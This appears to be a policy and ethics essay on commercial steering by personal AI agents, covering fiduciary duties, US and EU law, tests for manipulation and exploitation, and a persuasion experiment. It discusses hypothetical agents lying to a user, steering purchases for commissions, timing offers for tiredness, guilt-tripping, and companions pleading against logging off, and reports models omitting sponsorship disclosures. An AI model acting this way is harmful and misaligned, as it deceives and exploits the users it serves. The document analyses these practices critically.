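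An honest provider does not remove the problem entirely, because outside services can also steer an agent's suggestions towards their own products. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found such steering with simulated users. *Ads for Agents* (2026) covers the advertisements that some tool servers show to the agents connected to them.

### The argument that developers are fiduciaries

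If Ruth can't reliably detect or prevent steering, the provider may owe her more than an ordinary seller does. Lange argues that it does:

1. *Discretion.* The developer has continuing control over matters central to the user's welfare, including her time, attention and ability to make decisions.
2. *Vulnerability.* She can change her settings, share less or leave, but none of these protects her from choices the developer makes for its own reasons.
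3. *Reliance.* Her dependence on the developer's judgement grows with use.
4. *An undertaking.* A party becomes a fiduciary by undertaking, expressly or by implication, to act in another's interest when the other reasonably relies on it. Developers do this through design, by building assistants that present themselves as acting for the user and invite her to depend on them. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not cancel it.
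5. The developer therefore owes the user duties of loyalty, care, good faith and candour.

| Duty | What the developer must do | How Ruth's provider could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act in her interests and not put its own or a third party's first | It ranks kettles by commission |
| Care | Use informed judgement and look for harms that users can't see themselves | It never checks whether months of suggestions are leaving people in debt |
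| Good faith | Use its authority only for purposes she could reasonably expect | It makes the agent challenge her spending, overriding her settings, because staff think she should save |
| Candour | Tell her what she needs to know to protect herself, including later changes | It starts taking commissions in June and mentions this only in its revised terms |

The argument depends heavily on the undertaking. Lange accepts that employers are not fiduciaries merely because they have discretion over interests central to their employees' welfare. A sceptic could add that a friendly shop assistant also seems attentive, yet nobody expects loyalty from one. Lange answers that an undertaking is stronger if the system is built for advice or support, invites personal disclosure and is meant for long use. Ruth's agent fits this description, but the assistant on a flight-booking site might not, because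 customers may use it once and tell it little. Those customers would then have to rely on ordinary consumer law.

Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, bases a similar duty on the human-like design of conversational agents. One objection is that an assistant is just a tool and, like a hammer, owes nobody loyalty. Erickson replies that the companies can owe the duty instead, and that a hammer doesn't give personalised advice across someone's whole life. Another objection is that the duty is impractical, but Erickson points out that law firms and medical practices manage it. This precedent is weaker for an assistant funded by advertising, since clients, patients and insurers normally pay lawyers and doctors.

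Loyalty also requires more than avoiding harm. Lange gives the example of a trustee who invests trust money in a venture she profits from. She is in breach even if the venture succeeds, because the beneficiaries are entitled to a judgement free of that conflict of interest. By this standard, Ruth would only have to show that the commission had influenced the choice, not that the $48 kettle was worse.

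Lange does not object to a company making a profit or wanting people to use its product, as long as these interests don't override the user's. Conflicts show up in what the developer measures and trains for. Using signals of real benefit to the user creates no conflict. Relying on satisfaction scores, which are an imperfect guide to the user's interests, is at first a question of competence. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows the scores are misleading but doesn't correct them because doing so would reduce engagement. Training for engagement because it increases retention or revenue is a clear conflict of interest.

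### Eliminate, neutralise or cease

Lange takes a sequence of three remedies for conflicts of interest from fiduciary law. A developer must eliminate a conflict if it can. If it can't, it must neutralise the conflict, which means preventing it from shaping the developer's judgement. If it can't do that either, it must stop the conflicted activity.

Ruth's provider could eliminate the conflict over kettles by refusing commissions and charging her a flat fee. If it keeps the commissions, it could try to neutralise them by removing all commission data before the model compares products. Lange recommends four broader measures:

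- Separate the staff responsible for engagement from those who decide how the product treats users.
- Have independent reviewers check training and evaluation against users' interests.
- Record the basis for decisions that affect users.
- Make identifiable people accountable for those decisions.

If the commissions still influenced the results, the provider would have to stop letting the agent choose among products that pay them.

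Lange thinks neutralising a conflict of interest is harder for AI assistants than for financial advice. An adviser's commission is separate from the advice, whereas a commercial assistant's engagement figures are closely tied to what the developer trains it to achieve. A commission on kettles is easier to neutralise, because software can hide it from the model. It is harder to remove an interest in retention from a model whose training rewarded it for bringing people back. Charging Ruth a subscription doesn't remove that interest either, since the provider still wants her to renew.

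### Khan and Pozen's objections

In 2016 the legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating digital service providers in general as *information fiduciaries*, who would owe duties to the people whose data they hold. Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in 2019. Lange summarises their objections under three headings:

- *Structural conflict.* A company that lives by selling its users' attention to advertisers cannot put those users first without changing its business.
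- *Enforcement.* Such open-ended duties would be hard to enforce for services with enormous numbers of users.
- *Displacement.* Calling the companies fiduciaries could make stronger measures seem unnecessary.

Lange replies with a narrower proposal, under which the duties would apply only to assistants that people use over an extended period, and only where the conditions for a fiduciary relationship hold. The duties would require changes inside the company and would complement regulation and competition policy, not replace them.

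The narrower scope makes enforcement more manageable, though a popular assistant can have hundreds of millions of users. It does much less to address the structural conflict, because an assistant funded by advertising has the same divided interests as a social network. If the developer cannot eliminate or neutralise them, Lange's theory requires it to stop, and few companies will give up their main source of revenue voluntarily. Describing the duties as a complement to regulation doesn't guarantee that lawmakers will treat them as one. Lange recognises a related risk, that developers will adopt weak versions of the measures, claim to comply and leave the conflict intact.

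### The Stanford proposal

Genasci Smith and colleagues want Congress to create the duty by law. They doubt that courts will do so, because agency law requires the principal to have direct control over the agent's actions, which users don't have over developers and deployers. The duty would apply only while an agent acts for a user with delegated authority, and only within the scope of that authority. It would include at least four obligations:

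1. *Disclosure.* The company reveals commercial relationships that could influence the agent, such as referral fees and revenue sharing.
2. *No harmful steering.* It does not steer users towards its own or its partners' products in ways that "materially undermine the user's interests".
3. *Limits on data.* It uses data from the agent's work only to carry out the user's instructions. Any other use, including advertising and model training, needs informed consent.
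4. *Consent to serious actions.* It obtains the user's consent before certain high-stakes actions, or before acting in sensitive areas that the law defines, such as financial services.

They consider disclosure too weak by itself because it works only if people have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and somewhere else to go if they dislike the terms. Ruth would also need to know which options her agent passed over, and a notice that the provider "may earn a commission" doesn't identify the kettle she would otherwise have got. If the agent shops without asking for her approval, she may not see the notice until the kettle arrives.

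Disclosure may also fail because the model omits it. In the experiments on sponsored flights, the models often left the sponsorship out, so the provider's own software should add the notice rather than the model. Disclosure would still be useful to auditors, who could use a list of paying partners to decide which products to test.

Existing American rules offer some protection. The FTC's endorsement guidelines call for disclosing connections that could affect a recommendation's credibility, but it is unclear how the agency will apply them when an agent acts without the consumer's direct involvement. Its 2024 cases against AI companies concerned exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims about its AI lawyer, rather than hidden incentives.

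The proposal would probably not protect Ruth's kettle purchase at first. Genasci Smith and colleagues would start with regulated sectors such as healthcare and finance, where fiduciary duties already exist, so their clearest example, Amazon's shopping agent, might not be covered until later. A company could also argue that $12 does not "materially" undermine anyone's interests. The researchers recognise that private lawsuits would not be enough, because users cannot see the steering and each loses little. They also want companies to report incidents, such as an agent booking a costly partner hotel, to the FTC.

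### The AI AGENT Act

One bill in Congress would impose similar duties. Senator Mark Warner (2026), its sponsor, argued that an agent with access to a person's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like manner". He released a discussion draft on 29 June 2026 and introduced the bill as S. 5051 on 21 July, although Genasci Smith and colleagues still described it as a draft in August. As of July, the official record of the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026) showed that the Senate had referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) described it as pending there and expected it to change.

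The June draft of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* would let people appoint an agent to act for them on any online platform with more than 50 million American customers, on the same terms as if they used it themselves. The platform would have to provide a suitable interface for outside agents and could not reserve a better one for its own. If Ruth distrusted Amazon's agent, she could send another company's agent to shop on Amazon. Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into Agentic AI Regulation* expresses hope that truly independent agents could help people avoid manipulative designs and find better deals.

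Competition helps only if the other company is more loyal, so the draft also regulates the agents. Their providers would have to register with the FTC. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and never use it for advertising, behavioural profiling or sale;
- avoid benefiting itself to the user's detriment or causing her reasonably foreseeable harm;
- follow her directions and reasonable expectations, with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
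- keep records of its actions and show them to her on request;
- pass its authority to another company's agent only with her specific permission.

Neither a contract nor the user's consent could waive these duties. This is stricter than the Stanford proposal, which would permit advertising based on the agent's data if the user gave informed consent. The FTC could remove a provider from the register, and it would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting a fine. A provider that cost a million users $12 each could therefore face a serious penalty, even though no single user's loss would justify a lawsuit.

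However, the draft forbids an agent to act in ways that "benefit the custodial user agent to the detriment of the user", but it is the agent's provider that collects commissions. The clauses on foreseeable harm and reasonable expectations might cover the more expensive kettle, but a direct ban on benefiting the provider at the user's expense would be clearer.

Davis Wright Tremaine identifies other gaps. The bill does not settle when an agent's action legally binds its user, or who pays if the agent makes a mistake or an attacker manipulates it. It provides a separate access route for agents but does not address agents that control a browser and appear to be the user. Sellers will also try to influence agents directly, and legitimate advertising may be hard to distinguish from interference.

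Registration may not prove much either. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves. It would also presume that a provider complied if an approved outside body had certified its agents. That body could not get most of its revenue from any single provider, but all of it could come from industry fees. Genasci Smith and colleagues add that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have to develop standards for verifying an agent's identity and authority, but providers would not have to use them. They want Congress to make using the standards a condition of registration. The draft also counts someone who runs an agent for herself as a provider, so a person with OpenClaw on her own computer would have to register before using a platform's agent interface.

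The duties would also make it harder to fund assistants through advertising. Davis Wright Tremaine expects providers to move towards subscriptions or flat fees, which would reduce the conflict but could exclude people who can't afford them. Wu and colleagues respond to this kind of argument by saying that an assistant with ads is likely to be substantially less useful than one without them. Some people may still be better off with the free version, particularly if its ads are clearly separate from its recommendations.

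Even if the bill became law, an investigator might struggle to prove that an agent had steered its user. The draft requires records of the actions an agent took for its user, but does not explicitly mention the alternatives the agent rejected. Ruth could obtain every record the draft requires and see that her agent bought a $48 kettle, but not that it rejected an equally good one for $36.

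## Testing whether personalisation has become exploitation

Suppose an investigator did have a record of the rejected $36 kettle. The record might also show that the agent waited until 10:40 on a Thursday evening to offer the $48 one, because Ruth accepts more suggestions when she has worked late. To decide whether this was good timing or exploitation, the investigator would still need definitions that separate the two, and a test to apply to a particular message, price or delay.

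### Persuasion, manipulation and exploitation

*Persuasion* is steering that gives a person true and relevant reasons and leaves her to weigh them. For example, the agent is persuading Ruth if it truthfully tells her that the $48 kettle boils twice as fast. *Manipulation* is steering that bypasses or undermines a person's ability to decide based on reasons. *Exploitation*, as before, is taking unfair advantage of her for someone's gain. Either can happen without the other, because manipulation depends on how someone is influenced, while exploitation depends on who gains and whether the gain is fair.

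For example, Ruth's boiler fails on the coldest night of January. Her agent finds only one engineer who can come, and he wants $900 for a repair that normally costs $200. He admits that he can charge this because nobody else is available, and he does the job well. Ruth understands the offer and accepts it because burst pipes would cost her more. The engineer has taken advantage of her situation without manipulating her.

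The reverse happens when someone tricks a person for her own good. Ruth has put off a dental check-up for two years, so the agent tells her that the practice has only one appointment left this month, when it has eleven. She books it. The check-up is good for her and nobody profits at her expense, but the agent lied to get her to book it.

A provider therefore needs limits on both. A rule that the agent must never mislead Ruth would not have lowered the engineer's price, and a ban on commissions would not have prevented the lie about the dentist.

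### What makes steering manipulative

Definitions of manipulation differ between medicine, politics and law, but Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, finds that they all involve influencing a choice through deception or trickery. This covers the invented shortage of appointments but not the offer at 10:40, which may have contained nothing false.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as covertly influencing someone's decisions by targeting weaknesses in how she makes them. Ruth saw the kettle offer but not the reason for its timing, so the offer counts as manipulation. Personal data matters so much on this account because it reveals which weakness to target.

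Guilt trips are a counterexample to the claim that manipulation must be hidden. Suppose Ruth's aunt says, "After everything I did for you, you can't spare one weekend?" Ruth recognises the guilt trip as it happens, resents it and gives in. Most people would call this manipulative, although nothing about it is hidden. A defender of the claim could say that Ruth does not see exactly how the guilt affects her. But few people understand their own psychology that well, so almost all influence would then count as hidden.

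Klenk (2022) offers an alternative in *(Online) Manipulation: Sometimes Hidden, Always Careless*, where a manipulator wants someone to do, believe or feel something and doesn't care whether the method shows that person any reasons for it. The aunt fits this description because she would have said whatever worked. An agent trained only to get its suggestions accepted also fits, even if nobody at the company planned to trick users, because its training rewards any message that raises the acceptance rate, whether or not it informs the user.

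This definition may be too broad. Suppose Ruth asks her agent to play loud music at seven to get her out of bed. The music gives her no reason to get up, and the agent is indifferent to that, but the agent isn't manipulating her. Klenk could answer that Ruth already had her reasons when she made the request. That seems right, so a test for manipulation has to cover what the user asked for as well as what the agent did.

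### What makes an advantage unfair

In *Exploitation* (1996), the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argues that a person can agree to a deal, gain from it and still be exploited. Ruth is better off with a $900 repair than with a frozen house. Wertheimer judges whether a price is unfair by comparing it with the price in a competitive market, where neither side can take special advantage of the other's difficulties. If the going rate would have been $260 with several engineers available that night, the engineer's unfair gain was $640.

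Payday loans are a problem for this account. Many lenders compete for borrowers, and their rates partly reflect how often people fail to repay. On this account, then, a loan at the going rate is not exploitative, however desperate the borrower. A defender can reply that the injustice is the borrower's poverty, not the loan, but that is little help to a provider deciding whether its agent may promote such loans.

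Robert Goodin's *Exploiting a Situation and Exploiting a Person* (1987) focuses on the relationship between the two parties. A chess player who exploits a weak position doesn't wrong the opponent, because both are there to win. Exploiting a person means pressing an advantage when that is inappropriate. Goodin gives four cases: the other person has stopped playing for advantage, is unfit to play, is no match for the exploiter, or is at a disadvantage through grave misfortune. When Ruth delegated her shopping, she stopped bargaining with the agent and checking its claims as she would a salesman's. So a commission that seems acceptable for a shop assistant can be exploitative when her own agent's provider takes it.

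But an undertaker who charges an ordinary fee exploits nobody, despite earning a living from misfortune and serving people in no state to bargain. Goodin could say that this undertaker is not pressing the advantage, but we need some idea of an ordinary fee, such as Wertheimer's, to judge that. Wertheimer's comparison leaves out Ruth's trust in the agent to act for her. A practical test therefore has to cover both the terms and the relationship.

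### Five questions

These accounts suggest five questions to ask about any way an agent adapts to its user. Each comes with a check that an investigator or the provider can carry out.

1. *Whose aim does the adaptation serve?* For software, the aim is whatever the provider trained or instructed it to increase. Check whether the agent would have done the same if the provider had earned nothing from it.
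2. *Does it work through a weakness or through a reason?* A weakness may be tiredness or grief, or the user's reliance on the agent. Check whether she responds in the same way to the same facts when the weakness is absent, for example at ten in the morning.
3. *Would it still work if disclosed?* Write the honest explanation and imagine sending it: "I am showing you this now because you say yes more often when you are tired." A general notice that she is dealing with an AI does not count, because it doesn't reveal the method. Krook points to growing evidence that such labels can even deepen people's trust.
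4. *Would the user endorse it on reflection?* Ask her later, when the tiredness or distress has passed, and tell her what the agent did.
5. *Can she refuse at little cost?* Count money, time and discomfort, including the discomfort of refusing for the fourth time.

Each question gives the wrong answer in some cases if it is the only one asked.

| Question | Where it misleads by itself |
|---|---|
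| Whose aim? | The lie about the dentist served Ruth's interests. An honest shop serves its own. |
| Weakness or reason? | Ruth had an excellent reason to accept the $900 repair. |
| Works if disclosed? | Guilt works openly. A surprise party fails if disclosed and wrongs nobody. |
| Endorsed on reflection? | An agent that has gradually changed what Ruth wants may have secured her endorsement too. |
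| Easy to refuse? | Ruth could have declined the 10:40 offer with one tap, had she been alert enough to think about it. |

A reviewer therefore has to combine the answers. If someone other than the user gains, and the adaptation either works through the user's weakness or is burdensome to refuse, the reviewer should presume exploitation. The provider can rebut this by showing that the terms are no worse than the user would have got from a rival, and that it has not betrayed her reliance on the agent. If the adaptation works through a weakness or a false belief, the reviewer should presume manipulation, whoever gains, unless the user asked for the method in advance, understands it and can cancel it. If disclosing the adaptation would make it fail, somebody should find out why before the agent uses it again.

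These are presumptions because the answers are matters of degree. For example, most people are a little tired in the evening, and nearly every product earns money for someone. The higher the stakes and the more the agent knows about the user, the more evidence the provider should need to rebut the presumptions.

### Five hard cases

The table applies the questions to five things that Ruth's agent might do.

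| Adaptation | Whose aim? | Weakness or reason? | Works if disclosed? | Endorsed? | Easy to refuse? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes her wait a day before buying clothes, as she asked | Hers | Gives her time to consider her reasons | Yes | Yes, in advance | Yes, the next day | Neither |
| Sends a partner's discount when she is tired | The provider's and partner's | Weakness | Probably not | Unlikely | Less so when tired | Both |
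| Lets a hotel set her price from what she would pay | The hotel's | Her reliance on the agent | Probably not | Unlikely | Only if there are other rooms | Exploitation |
| Uses guilt to get her to take her medicine | Hers | Some of each | Probably | Perhaps | At an emotional cost | Manipulation |
| Acts as a companion and discourages her from logging off | The provider's | Weakness | Doubtful | Ask her the next day | At an emotional cost | Usually both |

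The saving lock is personalisation because Ruth chose the rule and it gives her more time to think, even though the agent uses its knowledge that she is impulsive, as an exploiter would. The verdict would change if a partner bank began paying the provider according to how much its users saved. The provider would then have a reason to make the lock last a month or to hide the button that removes it.

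Good timing can look very similar to exploitation. Suppose Ruth has asked to hear about walking boots, and a shop announces at nine in the evening that its sale ends at midnight. The agent should tell her, even if she is tired, because the offer will be gone by morning. It could also suggest an order that she can cancel for free the next day. An investigator could distinguish good timing from exploitation by checking whether the agent sends equally good offers from shops that pay nothing, and whether those also arrive late in the evening.

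Suppose Ruth would pay up to $260 for a room near her sister's. The hotel charges her $240, though other guests pay $190. She still gains $20 by staying there, but she would have gained $70 at the ordinary price. Economists call this price discrimination, and it can help people. The same hotel might offer a $140 room to a student who could not afford $190. Ruth can also see the price and accept or reject it, so charging it need not involve manipulation.

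How the hotel learned her limit matters more. If it guessed from her neighbourhood, she was dealing with a stranger whose interests she knew were opposed to hers, and it is natural to use Wertheimer's comparison with a competitive price. If her own agent told the hotel that her limit was $260, it gave away information she had shared to help it get her a good deal. An agent should therefore keep the most its user will pay confidential, and compare the price it is quoted with the price another customer would get.

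**The medicine.** "Your son was frightened the last time you had an attack" may be a true and relevant reason for Ruth to take her tablets. "He will be terrified again, and it will be your fault" adds pressure but no information. On Klenk's account, the agent is at fault if it would mention the boy whether or not this told Ruth anything new, and by the third message of the day it doesn't. She may also have a reason for skipping the tablets, such as a side effect, which the agent could discover by asking. If she had told it in January to nag her without mercy, the guilt would be closer to the loud music example. If a pharmacy paid the provider for each repeat prescription, the agent might be exploiting her as well.

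An hour with a companion agent may be the best part of an isolated person's day, so a long session is not evidence of exploitation. The test is whether the agent makes staying worthwhile or makes leaving unpleasant. When a user says goodnight, the reply "I'd like to hear how the interview goes" leaves them free to go. If the agent instead says "You're leaving already? I'll be all alone", it makes them feel responsible for a program's loneliness and gives them no good reason to stay. A provider that measures success by time spent will be tempted to keep the second message, because it may well keep people in the conversation longer.

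### The case for deep personalisation

*Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) argues that giving every user the same agent has serious drawbacks of its own, though it may seem the safe choice to anyone applying such a test.

Developers commonly train a model on people's comparisons of pairs of answers, combining all the comparisons into one score. If 60% of those people like direct answers and 40% like careful qualifications, the model learns to be direct. The model suits fewer people when they differ in several ways. If the majority is 60% on each of three unrelated preferences, such as directness, detail and formality, only 0.6³ of people, or about 22%, are in the majority on all three. Everyone else gets a model that is wrong for them in at least one respect.

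Gârbacea cites research showing that the people who supply the comparisons are mostly English-speaking, Western and educated, and that models asked what a wedding looks like tend to describe a Western one. A uniform model therefore imposes some people's preferences on everybody, usually without users being told. It may also make people more alike. In one study Gârbacea cites, prolonged use of language models produced a nearly 70% increase in essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

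On this view, personalisation can help people with minority tastes without making things worse for everyone else. Gârbacea reports that personalised models beat ordinary ones by 15–30% on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised tasks. Personalisation matters more in areas such as health, where a patient may need an explanation suited to her reading level and culture. Users' satisfaction with a uniform model is not good evidence against the case for personalisation, because they have never tried anything better.

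A uniform personal agent also could not use personal data to protect people. Treating everyone as alert and solvent would make it easier to audit, but if Ruth was tired, it could not hold offers until the morning, nor could it warn her against a loan if she was overdrawn.

Gârbacea takes the danger of manipulation seriously and describes how a system might gradually shift people's preferences towards whatever is commercially useful. Gârbacea replies that uniform models also manipulate people, by making them more alike, and that the risks of personalisation are manageable while the downsides of refusing it are certain. The first claim stretches the meaning of "manipulate". A model that defaults to a Western wedding for everyone is unfair to many people, but it doesn't target each of them when they are easiest to sway. The second claim depends on whether the safeguards work.

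The main safeguard is "bounded personalization", which lets an agent freely vary its style, tone, length and level of expertise. Personalisation needs transparency and user control when the topic is value-laden, the situation is emotionally charged or the user is vulnerable. Facts and safety information must be the same for everyone. The reasoning is that behaviour affecting other people calls for universal standards, while behaviour that mainly affects the user can follow her wishes.

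This is a sensible way to protect facts and third parties, but it does not by itself identify exploitation, which harms the user. It also lets tone vary freely, yet the guilt-inducing reminder and the companion's plea both work mainly through tone. To control them, a provider would have to treat them as emotionally charged situations, which means judging each adaptation by how it works as well as by what it changes.

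Letting only the user start certain changes would also help. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots, distinguishes customisation, which the user specifies, from changes that the system starts. Customisation is more transparent, but it takes effort and suits people who are confident with settings. A provider could let the agent learn on its own that Ruth likes short answers, but have it respond to her moods, debts or loneliness only in ways she has chosen, such as "no offers after nine".

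### What the EU's AI Act prohibits

Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, bans certain practices. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* explain the bans but do not bind courts. Providers and deployers that break the bans can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are so severe, the Commission advises interpreting the bans narrowly.

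Article 5(1)(a) concerns manipulation and has four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or the effect is to distort a person's behaviour materially. This means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she decides as she otherwise would not have.
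4. This causes significant harm to her or someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5(1)(b) applies when a system exploits a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, materially distorts behaviour, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

The Commission's interpretation settles some of the philosophers' disputes for legal purposes. The ban covers influence that a person notices but cannot resist, as well as hidden influence. It can also apply when nobody intended the manipulation, since a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data or from the feedback used to train it. A provider that has taken suitable preventive measures has a defence if the behaviour is merely incidental.

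The guidelines also list highly persuasive messages tailored to an individual's personal data as an example of a manipulative technique. Authorities normally assess the effect on an average member of the targeted group, but when the manipulation is closely tailored, they may consider the effect on the specific individual. Ruth's provider therefore could not defend a message aimed at her by showing that most people would have ignored it.

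The table applies Article 5 to the discount timed for Ruth's tiredness and to the companion that discourages her from leaving.

| Element | Tired-evening discount | Companion |
|---|---|---|
| On the market or in use | Yes | Yes |
| 5(1)(a): prohibited technique | Probably. The guidelines mention techniques that exploit "situational factors". | Probably. They describe a companion app whose emotional cues make users dependent. A claim to be lonely may also be deceptive. |
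| 5(1)(a) and (b): material distortion | Arguable. It needs evidence that she buys things she would refuse when rested. | Weak for one evening, stronger if she repeatedly stays for hours against her own plans. |
| 5(1)(a) and (b): significant harm | Not from one $30 purchase. Possibly from many, if she is in debt. | Not from a lost half-hour. Yes, if dependence seriously damages her health. |
| 5(1)(b): listed vulnerability | Not tiredness. Her debts might qualify if the agent targets them. | Not ordinary loneliness. A disability such as dementia would qualify. |
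| Likely result | Usually outside the ban | Banned only in serious cases |

Significant harm is the hardest condition to meet in both cases. Under the guidelines, authorities should consider how severe and lasting the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, and how separate effects add up. Suppose the agent's timing leads Ruth to make 70 purchases a year, at $30 each, that she would otherwise have refused. She loses $2,100 of the $3,000 she hoped to put towards her roof. That is arguably significant for her, but it might not be for someone richer. The authority would also need a plausible causal link between the timing and the purchases.

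Krook doubts that the Act can deal with harm that builds up over months of seemingly minor conversations, as when a therapy chatbot keeps reinforcing a user's low mood. The guidelines partly address this by recognising that psychological harm may accumulate and not be apparent at once. But an authority would still have to link the damage to conversations that each look harmless, and the evidence may be spread over a year of private messages.

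The Act also differs from the five questions in that neither ban requires anyone to gain, so a system can "exploit" a vulnerability under Article 5(1)(b) without exploiting the person in Wertheimer's sense. The $900 boiler repair, however, would probably be lawful under Article 5 even if an AI system had set the price, because Ruth understood the offer and nothing impaired her judgement.

Someone who runs an agent purely for personal use does not have the Act's duties for deployers. The agent's developer can still be liable, even if the software is free and open source, because the exemption for such software doesn't cover prohibited practices.

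### Ordinary consumer law

Most cases that fall short of significant harm come under consumer law, which in the EU still means the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. According to the Commission's guidelines, authorities need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer's decision, not that it did. Even accurate information can be misleading if a company presents it in a way that distorts the decision. The kettle and the tired-evening discount are therefore easier to challenge under the directive than under the AI Act.

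In the United States, the FTC applies separate tests for deception and unfairness under Section 5. A practice is *deceptive* if it involves a statement or omission that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and that matters to their choices. An agent that claims to work for Ruth but favours sellers that pay its provider, without telling her, could meet this standard. The discount might not meet it if everything in the message is true and the provider never claimed to time the offer for her benefit.

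A practice is *unfair* if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury, if consumers cannot reasonably avoid that injury, and if benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it. The FTC's 1980 statement on unfairness accepts that a small loss to each of many people can be substantial, so a $12 loss on each of a million kettles could qualify. The provider would argue that Ruth could have declined the evening discount. The FTC could reply that the provider chose that moment because she was least able to decline then. The statement recognises undue influence over highly susceptible people, such as selling fraudulent cures to people seriously ill with cancer.

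The companion is harder to challenge as unfair. Under the same statement, emotional harm does not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the FTC would have to show financial loss or damage to health. Personalised prices may also be lawful if the seller does not mislead anyone about them, though some states require more disclosure. New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act of 2025, for example, requires many sellers to display a notice when an algorithm has set a price using the customer's personal data. Ruth would learn from the notice that an algorithm had used her data to set the $240 price of her room, but not what other guests had paid.

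### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

The EU may soon have more specific rules. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a proposal published on 11 November, would replace the 2005 directive with a regulation that applies directly in every member state. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the European Parliament and the Council have not yet taken positions on it. The rules would apply 12 months after the final text enters into force. The Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover for certain widespread infringements.

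Article 26 covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. According to Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026), a user would choose at the start whether to confirm every contract, only those that meet criteria she sets, or none, and could change this choice at any time. If a merchant pays the provider, or the provider has any other conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get her confirmation whatever she had chosen. So if Ruth had chosen not to confirm any contracts, a subscription-funded agent could buy her kettle without asking, but one earning a commission would need her confirmation.

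That rule addresses the provider's aim, but it relies on Ruth's judgement when she confirms. If the agent asks at 10:40 on a Thursday, she may confirm for the same reason she would have accepted the discount. Article 26 also excludes financial services, so it would not cover payday loans.

The proposal also changes the definition of a vulnerable consumer. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome its recognition that vulnerability can result from personal circumstances, not just from categories such as age or disability. But the circumstance must be "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment", a test that a bereavement might meet but an ordinary late night might not. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that vulnerability online depends on the situation,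 and that exhaustion, loneliness or money trouble can change how anyone responds to commercial pressure. Before the proposal, a policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) suggested a broader rule, under which exploiting such digital vulnerability would itself breach a company's duty of professional diligence.

The proposal makes two useful changes for the companion. Continuing to use a service would count as a commercial decision, so a company could break the law by keeping Ruth talking even if she buys nothing. Article 17 also recognises that some AI interactions, along with features such as autoplay, encourage compulsive use. But according to Domínguez de Olazábal, companies would mostly have to provide an off switch. The Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly because it would disrupt business models. Yet 58% of the consultation respondents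 who supported EU action on addictive design preferred to opt in. An off switch is least likely to help someone who is already attached to the companion, because she would have to turn off the behaviour that makes it seem to want her to stay.

Article 13 would restrict personalised prices that are reasonably likely to cause harm, but only if the seller knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor or vulnerable. Sellers would not have to collect more data to find out. If Ruth's agent tells a hotel only that she will pay up to $260, the hotel does not learn about her overdraft. The agent's provider knows about the overdraft but does not set the price.

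## Measuring exploitation in experiments and audits

A provider's knowledge of Ruth's overdraft endangers her only if someone can use it to influence her decisions. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, published in September 2026, Rahman, Cowan and Desai tested whether an AI adviser influences people more when it ties its advice to their circumstances.

### Advice tied to a person's circumstances

The researchers asked 240 Americans who had invested in shares to rank three pharmaceutical companies as long-term investments. The companies were real but unnamed, and each came with market data, an argument for buying and an argument against. None of the six possible rankings was objectively correct. Participants then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 and ranked them again. The model argued for a ranking that the software had chosen in advance, regardless of what the participant thought.

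Rahman and colleagues independently varied two kinds of personalisation. Style matching adapted the model's tone, punctuation and reply length to the participant's personality. Context matching tied each argument to facts about the participant, such as job, age, income, household and values. The model used the same evidence and sequence of arguments in every group.

| Kind of personalisation | Changed their ranking with it | Changed their ranking without it |
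|---|---|---|
| Context matching | 59.2% | 35.0% |
| Style matching | 53.3% | 40.8% |

Context matching also doubled the odds of moving further towards the model's ranking (odds ratio 2.04, 95% confidence interval 1.23 to 3.38). The difference for style matching was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and style matching did not bring people any closer to the model's view.

Participants could tell that something was influencing them, and those who got context matching rated the model's influence on them at 5.20 out of 7, compared with 4.46 for the rest. But the two groups' ratings of how trustworthy, intelligent and correct the model was did not detectably differ, so a provider that tracked only those ratings would have seen almost no sign of the influence. People who had disagreed most with the model at the start moved furthest towards its position, partly because they had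 more room to move, even though they rated its advice as less correct.

This is evidence of influence, which exploitation requires, but the money was hypothetical, nobody in the experiment profited, and no participant ended up with a worse set of shares. Participants' stated likelihood of investing in the company the model favoured rose by about the same amount with and without context matching, so context matching changed how they ranked the companies without making them any keener to invest. The comparison with style is also a little unfair, because participants noticed the context matching far more. The model was also persuasive without personalisation, since 26.7% of participants who got neither kind changed their ranking.

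### Why other studies disagree

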